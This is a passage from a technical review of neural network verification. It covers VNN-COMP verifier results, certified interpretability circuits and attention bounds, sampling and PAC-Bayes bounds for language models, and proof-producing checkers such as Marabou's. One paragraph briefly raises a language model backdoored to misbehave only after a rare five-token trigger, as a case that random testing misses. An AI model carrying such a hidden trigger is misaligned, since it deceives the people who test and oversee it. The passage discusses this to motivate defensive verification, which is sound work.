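The networks with 67 and 68 million weights are easy to verify partly because few of their inputs vary. A verifier can divide a region with two or five dimensions into small pieces, but it can't do this with thousands of dimensions.

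VGG16 is the largest network in the competition. The properties to be verified for it allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, but Ladner and colleagues do not report how large the changes are. Fifteen of the 18 proofs took less than half a minute. The other three took more than 1,000 seconds each, and only one other tool proved any of those three. The 18 proofs therefore don't show that verifiers can handle large input changes on a network this size.

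The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller. The benchmark's designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and the models classify only about 60% of their images correctly. Even at ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties within the 100-second limit for each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 in about a second each, but this result is hard to interpret. ACT gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks, and this one may not expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs, because its designers removed the images for which they could find a counterexample.

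The type of nonlinear step matters too. In the traffic sign benchmark, the networks round many of their internal values to +1 or −1. The best tool found 36 counterexamples among 45 instances, and no tool proved any property.

Training can make networks easier to certify. For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image networks with a method that partly rewards tight interval bounds. He gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network, and it failed to finish on 5% of the images overall. Training for a larger radius lowers accuracy. The design that reached 83.5% accuracy for a radius of 2/255 in the earlier example reaches 57.2% for 8/255, with a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

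The verifier's time limit can affect comparisons between networks. At radius 2/255, a wider version of this network is more accurate than the narrower one, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy is lower (60.3% against 66.0%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wide network and 6.6% for the narrow one. If both networks were robust on all the images where it timed out, the wide one would be ahead, with 74.6% against 72.6%, so the certificates don't show which network is more robust.

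### Circuits that agree with the full network

Verifiers can also help researchers who study the inside of a network. A circuit is a set of components thought to produce some behavior by itself. To test a circuit, researchers usually fix all the other components at constant values, a form of ablation called patching, and compare the outputs on sample inputs. The result may not hold for inputs they didn't sample.

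Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, had a verifier compare the outputs over a whole region. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network, and both parts receive the same input. The verifier then has to prove that

‖circuit(x) − network(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in the region

where δ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. This is the equivalence property from VNN-COMP, with the circuit as the second network. To find a circuit, the method begins with the full network and tries to remove one component at a time. It leaves a component out only if the verifier can still prove the inequality.

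They compared this with a sampling-based version of the same search, using α,β-CROWN and image networks from earlier verification research. Each figure is an average over 100 circuits. Components are neurons for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other networks.

| Images | Size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
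| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The certified search returns only robust circuits by design, and these are only 2% to 26% larger than the sampled ones. Most sampled circuits therefore lack only a few of the components they would need to match the network throughout the region. However, the certified search takes up to 50 minutes for one circuit in a small network, while the sampled search takes less than half a second.

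Similarly, a circuit may work with one set of patching constants and fail with another. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certify circuits for every set of values that the removed components can take on inputs in a region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with ordinary constants passed this test. The certified circuits were about the same size as the others, and slightly smaller for handwritten digits.

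Removing components one at a time can leave a circuit that is larger than necessary. Suppose three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with XOR, so the two copies of x₁ cancel and the result is x₂. Removing one copy of x₁ breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the result unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search can't get stuck like this if adding components never breaks a working circuit. They also give conditions that guarantee this, including certifying both kinds of robustness at once. Another method looks for small sets of components such that every working circuit must contain at least one component from each set. These sets give a lower limit on the size of any working circuit, and in some runs the search found a circuit of exactly that size, which is therefore the smallest possible.

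A certified circuit is only a list of components. The certificate shows that the rest of the network barely affects the output near the chosen images, but someone still has to work out what the components do.

### Certified statements about attention

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* applies the same approach to attention, where the quantity to bound is how a head distributes its shares. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before the first layer. The method lets every number in every embedding vary by up to ε and tries to certify one of three statements:

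- The same token, or the same k tokens, always get the largest shares.
- A chosen group of tokens always gets at least a given total share.
- The entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly the head spreads its attention, stays within a given range.

Ordinary bounds treat the shares as independent, even though they must add up to 1. Suppose the shares of three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. The first token takes at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second gets at most 0.3, and the first always leads it by at least 0.2. The ranges alone would allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5.

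The method gains more from how it treats raw attention scores. A score is the product of two quantities that both depend on the input. CROWN bounds this product with linear functions, but this method keeps it as a quadratic polynomial, using an extension of zonotopes that allows products of their terms. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so to certify the top token, the method only has to show that that token's score stays above all the others.

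The table gives the share of cases in which each method certified the top token. The "no attack" column gives the share in which random sampling and gradient attacks found no counterexample, so no sound method can certify a larger share.

| Model and layer | ε | New method | No attack | CROWN | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 51.2% | 3.8% |
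| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% | 10.7% |

In the first layer of GPT-2 small (124 million weights), the method certifies nearly everything that could be true. In the second layer, the gap between what it certifies and what could be true is 30 percentage points. For GPT-2 medium (355 million weights), the gap is about 50 points even at half the radius, and each input takes about 45 minutes.

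Only the first-layer results are strict proofs. For later layers, the method approximates the preceding layers by a linear function and needs a limit on the approximation error, which it estimates from samples and multiplies by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Attacks on 450 combinations of input and radius found no false result, which is encouraging, but a bound that depends on samples isn't proven. The paper also gives a proven limit on the error, but it is much looser. For the full GPT-2 small, the method certified, again using sampled limits, that the predicted next token stays ahead of the other 19 most likely candidates for 90% of inputs, and ahead of the whole vocabulary for 40%.

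The regions are also very small. At ε between 0.001 and 0.002, the embeddings move only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different token. No other text lies inside such a region, so the certificate covers slight changes to the embeddings but not any change of wording. For BERT-tiny, the paper also tested regions up to 3,500 times as wide that contain five paraphrases of a sentence. Two heads in the first layer had passed every test in the small regions, but across three sets of paraphrases, one kept its top token in 43% to 57% of cases and the other in 0% to 57%.

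The paper used its first-layer certificates to re-examine a published finding by Kevin Wang and colleagues, who had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, 0.1 and 0.10, that attend to an earlier copy of a repeated word. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, at ε = 0.0005, the method certified head 0.10's top token every time and head 0.1's only once. First-layer bounds are close to the limits found by attacks, so this difference is probably real. It was partly visible without certificates, since head 0.10 showed the expected pattern on all 60 unmodified sentences and head 0.1 on only 36.

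Stable attention is not always a sign that a head matters. In the pattern-completion example described earlier, gradient-based pruning would discard the head with less stable attention, which varies because it follows the input. Keeping that head gave better accuracy under attack, 84.5% on average over 20 training runs, against 78.5% with gradient-based pruning. The certificate measured stability correctly in both heads, but the researchers still had to work out whether the task needed stable attention.

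## Statistical bounds from sampling and what proofs add

A much easier way to bound a network's accuracy is to run it on randomly drawn inputs, count the mistakes and add a margin for sampling error. The sample may happen to contain unusually few of the inputs that the network gets wrong, so the result is not a proof. But the chance of this is easy to limit, so the bound holds with a stated probability.

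### The test-set bound

Draw n inputs independently from the distribution D. Let p be the network's true accuracy and p̂ the share of the drawn inputs that it gets right. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is too high by t or more:

P(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

To accept a chance δ of being wrong, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t:

t = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true accuracy is above p̂ − t, where p̂ is the accuracy on the sample. For 10,000 inputs and δ = 1%, the margin t is √(4.6/20,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. A network that scores 97% on such a sample is therefore at least 95.5% accurate, with 99% confidence.

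The sampling bound does not depend on the number of weights or the number of possible inputs. For the networks that pick the largest of twenty numbers, the cubic proof certifies an accuracy of at least 88.4%, while a sample of 10,000 sequences with 99.5% correct answers would support a statistical lower bound of 98.0%.

The confidence level describes the procedure. Someone who uses it on many networks will get a wrong bound at most 1% of the time, but won't know which bounds are wrong. Raising the confidence level widens the margin slowly, because the margin depends on δ only through a logarithm. Reducing δ from 1% to one in a million widens the margin from 1.5 to 2.6 points.

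Lack of independence is a more serious problem. Suppose the 10,000 inputs are prompts from 100 users, each of whom sent almost the same prompt 100 times. The sample then contains little more information than 100 independent draws, for which the margin is 15 points.

The developer must also choose the network before drawing the test inputs. If a developer tests 100 networks on the same 10,000 inputs and keeps the best, its score may be partly due to luck. To correct for this, the developer can allow each network an error chance of δ/100, which keeps the chance of any wrong bound to at most δ but widens the margin to 2.1 points.

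### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when failures are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, it would require 1.5 trillion draws without a failure. A direct calculation does far better. If the network fails with probability q, the chance of n draws without a failure is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ exp(−qn)

If q were larger than ln(1/δ)/n, this chance would be below δ. So after n draws without a failure,

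q ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million failure-free draws. If one of the draws is a failure, the same bound takes about 4.7 million. The Clopper–Pearson method extends the calculation to any number of failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which so few failures would occur with probability δ.

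Even millions of draws may be too few to reveal a failure. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* that a well-aligned language model may produce no unsafe output under any feasible sampling budget.

Showing that rare failures exist is easier than ruling them out. A language model computes a probability for each token it might write, so anyone with access to these numbers can calculate the probability of a particular response. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses found by a search gives a lower bound on the total probability of harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activity to decide which beginnings of a response to explore first, and obtains useful lower bounds even when the true probability is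 extremely small. A low lower bound is no evidence of safety, because the search may have missed other harmful responses.

### Sampled certificates for language models

Several groups apply these methods to language models and call the results certificates, although they hold only with a stated confidence. They write a program that generates random prompts, run the model on a sample of them, judge each response, and apply the Clopper–Pearson method to the counts. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of unbiased responses this way. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) uses questions generated from databases of linked facts, including medical ones, with distracting text and synonyms added. Its bounds cover a very large set of possible questions instead of a fixed test.

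The prompts can also describe situations. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for writing prompt distributions. In one example, Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, advises a car turning right in the rain. The paper found that the model gives a safe answer with a probability of at most 10%. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) sampled multi-turn conversations, and its lower bound on the risk reached 70% for the worst model.

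A few hundred samples can be enough to establish that a failure is frequent. *BEAVER* (2025) reports a test of five models on 300 prompts drawn from an adversarial distribution about private information. A deterministic method bounds the model's risk on each prompt, so only the choice of prompts is random. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution are risky for each model. At 99% confidence, the lower bounds fall by only one or two percentage points.

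All these figures depend on the prompts the researchers chose to generate. Leaks could be very rare in ordinary use even if 42% of the prompts in an adversarial distribution are risky, and a good result on one distribution guarantees nothing about another.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also establish local robustness, provided that people use a modified classifier. Randomised smoothing turns a network f into a smoothed classifier g. Given an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in x, runs f on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that f gives this answer on a noisy copy. If p is above ½, g gives the same answer for every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

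σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x, and moving x moves the cloud without changing its shape. In the worst case for a given p, a flat boundary separates the majority answer from all the others, and x moves straight towards it. For a share p of the cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. The majority changes only when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that nobody can certify a radius larger than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from p alone.

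Since p is unknown, the method uses a lower confidence bound on it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes a setting with 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error per input. If σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p is 0.989, Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, and the certified radius is about 1.1. The method abstains if the bound is ½ or less.

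If the network gave all 100,000 copies the same label, the radius would still be only 1.9, because a sample of that size can't rule out a failure rate of 0.007%. A million copies with the same label would raise the radius to just 2.2. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers p.

Smoothing avoids the usual doubt about whether samples are independent, because a computer generates the noise. It also treats f as a black box, so f can have any size and design. But the guarantee covers g, not f, and each certificate at this setting takes 100,000 runs of the network, whereas a network with a known Lipschitz constant needs only one.

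### Bounds from the training data

A test set uses up labelled examples that could have gone into training. Using the training examples for the bound as well is harder, because training selected the network for doing well on exactly those examples. The remedy for 100 candidate networks also works here, with unequal shares of δ. Before seeing the data, choose a code that describes every possible network by a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. Allow a network with an L-bit description an error chance of δ · 2⁻ᴸ. For any such code these chances add up to at most δ, so the bounds for all networks hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Putting δ · 2⁻ᴸ into the formula for the margin gives

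true error ≤ training error + √( (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

This is a compression bound. For a single network chosen in advance, L is zero and the formula reduces to the test-set bound. Compression bounds belong to a larger family called PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). These replace the code with any probability distribution over networks, provided the distribution is chosen before seeing the data. They can also bound the average error of a random mixture of networks.

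A network with a billion 16-bit weights, described by listing every weight, would need more than five billion examples before the margin fell below 100 percentage points. Researchers therefore look for networks with short descriptions. They can use any search method, because the bound depends only on the length of the description and the training error.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, gave the first informative bounds of this kind for language models, counting each training document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) notes that these bounds worked only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that write ungrammatical text. It obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights by counting each token as an example instead, which requires a different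 inequality because successive tokens are not independent. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, tightened the bounds with an inequality that accounts for the variance of the loss.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, have since obtained the best bounds for models with billions of weights. They describe a model by its training instead of its weights:

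1. The model being described, called the student, generates numbered candidate texts from a known random seed.
2. A teacher model trained on real data selects one of them, in such a way that the selected texts follow the teacher's own distribution.
3. The student trains on the selected text, and the code records only its number.

Anyone with the seed and the list of numbers can repeat the training and get the same student. The numbers take few bits to encode when teacher and student nearly agree, and the length of the code doesn't depend directly on the student's number of weights.

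For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for efficient use of computation, the code takes about one bit per weight. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the main term in the margin on log-loss is then about 0.4, compared with 1.5 for a code with four bits per weight. Guessing evenly among the 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. Larger models need fewer bits per weight, so the bound gets tighter with size. But it applies to the student, not the teacher. Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without producing the code, because producing it can be prohibitively slow.

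A model can have a low next-token loss without being useful or safe. Two studies from 2026 bound more practical quantities by describing only the changes made in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with four billion weights on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a teacher without tight restrictions, then trained a student to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. At 95% confidence, the bounds are 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. By comparison, a test on 10,000 fresh problems would have a margin of 1.2 points.

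*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) studies models that judge whether another model's response is safe. In the most compact setting, describing the change to a judge with eight billion weights takes 80 bits, plus a small overhead. On a benchmark with 300,567 examples, the most compact method bounds the error at no more than 17% to 23%, depending on the judge. Standard fine-tuning gives vacuous bounds on the same data, because even the shortest description of the change has 800,000 bits.

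These bounds hold only if nobody used the examples to build the original model, which is hard to guarantee for a public benchmark. They also stop holding if anyone changes the model being judged, its system prompt or the mix of prompts.

Here too, a held-out test usually gives a tighter bound. With the simple formula above, 80 bits and the 792 examples of the smallest benchmark give a margin of 19 percentage points at 95% confidence. Setting half the examples aside as a test set reduces the margin to 6 points but leaves only the other half for training. The formula that Lamb and colleagues use is tighter when errors are rare, but so is the Clopper–Pearson method for a test set. Lamb and colleagues argue that labelled safety data can be too scarce to set aside, and that a test score does not show which properties of a model help it generalise. The second argument is stronger, because compression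 bounds are more useful for explaining why a model generalises than for certifying how well it does.

### Comparison with proofs

| | Test on fresh inputs | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 − δ, cheap to raise | no risk of an unlucky draw |
| Inputs | independent draws from D | D enters as a formula |
| Failure rate below one in a million | three million failure-free runs | a certified accuracy above 99.9999% |
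| Access | permission to run the network | the weights |
| Cost | the same number of runs for any network | depends on the network's size and design |

For average performance on inputs that people can sample and label, testing is the better tool. With 99% confidence, 96 correct answers in a row establish an accuracy of at least 95.3%, the same bound that the cubic proof certifies for the networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Those 96 runs take roughly 24 times as much computation as the proof, by Gross and colleagues' operation counts, but they don't require anyone to study the network first. No such proof exists for a large language model. Chaudhary and colleagues add in *Lumos* that the developers of the leading models keep the weights private, so outsiders can only sample.

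Proofs are worth the effort when failures are rare and someone may search for them. For example, a language model might misbehave only after a particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, five random tokens match that sequence about once in 3 · 10²³ tries, so random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows the sequence can use it every time. A proof that covers every input would have to rule out such triggers. Sampling can also miss failures in small networks. Of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by sampling, at most 46.5% matched the full network throughout the input region being checked when they were tested with a verifier.

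A loose proof of average accuracy doesn't have this advantage. The cubic proof leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences uncertified, and the network could fail on any of them. To prove a failure rate below one in a million, it would have to leave at most 16 uncertified. Heuristic estimates are meant to cover such rare events without a proof or a sample that contains one.

Proofs and sampling can also be combined. A verifier can certify individual inputs with certainty, and running it on a random sample estimates the share of inputs it can certify. For one image network in VNN-COMP, that share is 66.04% on 10,000 test images. If those images are independent draws, then with 99% confidence the verifier could certify at least 64.5% of all images from the same source.

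## How someone else can check a certificate

Someone can check one of the cubic certificates by reading the soundness argument and rerunning the bound computation, which takes less than two minutes. General-purpose verifiers are harder to check. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) estimates that α,β-CROWN and its competitor NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of code. A soundness argument shows that the method is right, but a bug in the code can still produce a false answer, and rerunning the program would repeat the error.

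### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The VNN-COMP organisers count how often each tool gives a wrong answer or reports a counterexample without supplying a valid one. Ladner and colleagues list these errors for 2026:

| Tool | Final place | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 13 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 94 |
| nnenum | 11 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 2 |
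| CORA | 6 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 |

The other five tools had none. Agate is an unfinished program by a single developer, David Shriver. He says a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples in its output. The organisers credited Agate with 254 proofs and no counterexamples, so most of its errors were probably unusable counterexamples rather than false proofs.

A low count is only weak evidence that a tool is sound, because nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance. When two tools' results conflict, the organisers accept the reported counterexample if it works and otherwise accept the reported proof. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and can report that a property holds if it finds no violation. The organisers credited it with 204 proofs, although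 its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

Some benchmarks are meant to expose unsound tools. One contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, and another consists of networks built from logic puzzles with known answers. The competition's organisers also deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one.

Vibecheck, the runner-up written with Claude Code, claimed 1,947 proofs and has no recorded errors. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI system what it should do, often without reading the code closely. The competition result is encouraging, but the verifier could still have bugs that no counterexample has exposed. If each answer came with a proof that a separate program could check, it would matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

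### Why a counterexample is easier to check

When a verifier reports that a property is false, it can supply an input that violates the property, and anyone can check this by running the network on that input. The VNN-COMP organisers do this with a fixed version of standard software. In 2026 they required the input to lie exactly inside the specified region. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still got its points, because rounding could explain the difference. But the organisers did not use such a result to penalise tools that claimed to have proved the property.

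In earlier years they had also allowed a small tolerance on the region. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both count as correct, because one had proved the original property and the other had found a counterexample just outside the region.

If a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, a checker has no input to run through the network. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, point out that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even for simple properties of ReLU networks. Any counterexample is a short proof that one exists. If there were also always a short proof when none exists, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. So for some networks, a proof that no counterexample exists is probably very long in any format.

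### A proof tree and Farkas' lemma

Isac and colleagues developed the first method for producing such proofs and added it to a verifier called Marabou. Marabou uses branch and bound, so its search forms a tree, and each branching splits on the sign of one ReLU's input. The proof records this tree and, for each leaf (a case Marabou did not need to split further), a short proof that the case is impossible.

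Suppose a network computes y = 2 · ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y is always below 3. Interval bounds would prove this immediately, but we use it as an example because its tree is small. A counterexample would need y ≥ 3, and we look for one in two cases.

If x is positive or zero, then y = 2x. A counterexample would have to satisfy y ≤ 2x, x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 3. Multiply the second inequality by 2, write all three with "≤", and add them:

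| Multiplier | Inequality after multiplying |
|---|---|
| 1 | y − 2x ≤ 0 |
| 2 | 2x ≤ 2 |
| 1 | −y ≤ −3 |
| Sum | 0 ≤ −1 |

The sum is false, so no x and y satisfy all three inequalities. The proof for this leaf is the list of multipliers (1, 2, 1).

If x is negative or zero, then y = 0. Adding y ≤ 0 and −y ≤ −3 gives 0 ≤ −3, so the proof for the second leaf is (1, 1).

A checker for this kind of proof does the following:

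1. It confirms that the cases at each branching cover every possibility.
2. For each leaf, it writes down the inequalities that follow from the network, the property and the splits leading to that leaf.
3. It confirms that no multiplier is negative, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse an inequality.
4. It adds up the multiplied inequalities and accepts the leaf only if the variables cancel and leave a false statement.

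Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution. The verifier finds them by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, which it does anyway to rule out the case. The checker only multiplies and adds, and it doesn't have to trust the multipliers it is given. If someone supplied (1, 1, 1) for the first leaf, the sum would be −x ≤ −2, which is true whenever x is at least 2, so the checker would reject the proof.

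Marabou uses a more compact form, in which only the equations have multipliers and these may be negative. Let Σ cᵢxᵢ = 0 be the sum of the multiplied equations, where each variable xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The leaf is impossible if the largest value the left side can take is below zero:

Σ cᵢuᵢ (over positive cᵢ) + Σ cᵢlᵢ (over negative cᵢ) < 0

The proof for the first leaf is a single number, the multiplier −1. Multiplying the equation y − 2x = 0 by −1 gives 2x − y = 0, but 2x − y is at most 2 · 1 − 3 = −1, so it can't be zero.

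Verifiers also avoid some splits by deducing facts from the shape of the ReLU. For example, if ReLU(b) is at most 5, then b is at most 5. Adding up linear inequalities doesn't produce this bound, so the proof format has separate rules for such steps. Marabou stores each deduced bound as a lemma with its own proof.

On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, recording the proofs increased Marabou's running time by an average of 5.7%. Checking a proof was usually much faster than the original search.

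### Removing lemmas that a proof does not need

Marabou stores lemmas that the proof may turn out not to need, so the proofs become very large. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, report that an average ACAS Xu proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers, one for each lemma or leaf. On 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, checking a proof took 27 minutes on average, while the verification took 21.

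One of the two ways they shorten proofs is to trace which lemmas each leaf uses, which lemmas those use, and so on, and then delete all other lemmas. This removes most of the unnecessary lemmas.

The second way uses slack in the contradictions. Suppose that in the first leaf above, the original range allowed x to be as large as 1.4, and a lemma had reduced this to 1. Without the lemma, 2x − y is at most 2.8 − 3 = −0.2, which is still below zero, so the lemma is unnecessary for this leaf. The program tries to remove lemmas one at a time, as long as the result stays negative. One version starts with the lemmas that depend on the most others, because removing them may make further lemmas unnecessary.

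The table shows average results for that version on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66 s | 8 s |
| Safety of controllers | 163,592 | 51,493 | 14 s | 3 s |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| Sentence classification | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

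Across all six benchmarks, proofs became 37% to 82% smaller, and checking time fell by 30% to 88%. Verification took 7% to 20% longer on most benchmarks. Minimisation also saves memory, because the program can delete unused lemmas during the search. With tracing alone, Marabou no longer ran out of memory on any ACAS Xu query. It produced proofs for 107 queries instead of 82, though 29 others now reached the five-hour time limit.

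The networks are still small, with 300 ReLUs in each ACAS Xu network and 1,750 in the one for handwritten digits. Isac and colleagues included every VNN-COMP benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou runs reasonably well.

### A proof format for several verifiers

Duong and colleagues' format works with any verifier that splits on ReLUs. They adapted NeuralSAT, which two of them develop, and α,β-CROWN to produce proofs in this format. Each proof contains only the tree, written as a list of its leaves. One leaf might be "neuron 4 is inactive", and another "neuron 4 is active and neuron 2 is inactive". The proof file contains no multipliers or weights, and the checker reads the weights from the network file.

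The checker, about 800 lines of code, independently tests whether each leaf is impossible. For each one, it translates the network, the property and the leaf's conditions into an optimisation problem and passes this to Gurobi, a commercial solver. If Gurobi finds that none of these problems has a solution, the checker accepts the proof. The checker can process several leaves at once. It can also try the parent of a group of leaves first, since ruling out the parent also rules out the leaves below it.

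They tested the format on 400 true properties of 16 networks with between 27,000 and 1.7 million weights. Within 1,000 seconds per property, NeuralSAT and the new checker completed both the proof and the check for 363 properties, while Marabou and its checker did so for 70. Much of this difference may come from the verifiers, because a checker can't start until there is a proof. A fairer comparison used 54 problems that Marabou had solved. The slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with the new one.

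Leaving out the multipliers makes proofs short, but the checker has to do more work. The average NeuralSAT proof has 95 leaves and about 600 neurons that could still be either active or inactive. Gurobi may have to split on these neurons itself, which repeats part of the search. α,β-CROWN's proofs have more leaves, 230 on average, but about 400 such neurons. The checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs, depending on the verifier and its settings.

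Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they don't have to produce these proofs. In VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN proved properties of a network with 138 million weights, about 80 times as many as the largest network in these tests. Both proof formats also require piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU. Neither covers transformers, because softmax is not piecewise linear.

Verifying a smaller network in place of the original could make larger networks manageable to verify. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) combines two proofs. One shows that the property holds for a simplified network, and the other shows that the simplified network's possible outputs include everything the original can produce.

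Suppose three neurons always have values between 0.4 and 0.5 and feed a later neuron with weights 1, 2 and 3. Their total contribution is between 2.4 and 3.0. The simplified network drops the three neurons and adds an unknown number from this range to the later neuron's input. If no number in the range leads to a violation, the original network is safe too. If some number does, the violation may not exist in the original network, so the method restores some of the detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and have not yet measured how much time or memory it saves.

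### Checkers and certifiers that are themselves verified

A checker can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and uses rounded arithmetic. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), a useful checker should be much simpler than the verifier and provide strong guarantees. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) says that formally verifying a whole verifier is usually intractable, but verifying a checker is realistic.

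Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They proved in Imandra that the program is sound, including the step that relies on Farkas' lemma. The checker avoids rounding errors but can be slower. A preliminary version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users trade reliability for speed, and one of its settings accepted parts of a proof without checking them.

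When a bound computation is simple enough, researchers can verify its code directly, and no separate proof is needed for each answer. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) does this for a method based on Lipschitz bounds. Its code is in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what a program must achieve and the system checks a proof that it does. The specification says that the program may answer "Certified" for an output vector v′ and a distance e only if

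for every input v that produces v′, and every u within distance e of v, the network gives u and v the same answer

In the terms used for compact proofs, the program is C and the proof that Dafny checks is Q. An outsider then doesn't need to check a long pen-and-paper argument or compare it with the code. This works well for Lipschitz bounds because the computation is short.

Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, verified the part of their verifier, VERAPAK, that divides a region of inputs into boxes. VERAPAK passes these boxes to other programs, which try to prove each one safe or find a counterexample in it. For example, a two-input region measuring 10 by 8, divided into four parts along each side, becomes 16 boxes of 2.5 by 2. If the partitioning code lost a box, VERAPAK could report the region as safe without having examined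 all of it. Davis and colleagues used Dafny to prove that the boxes always add up to the original region and that the process eventually stops, even if the other programs never prove a box safe or find a counterexample.

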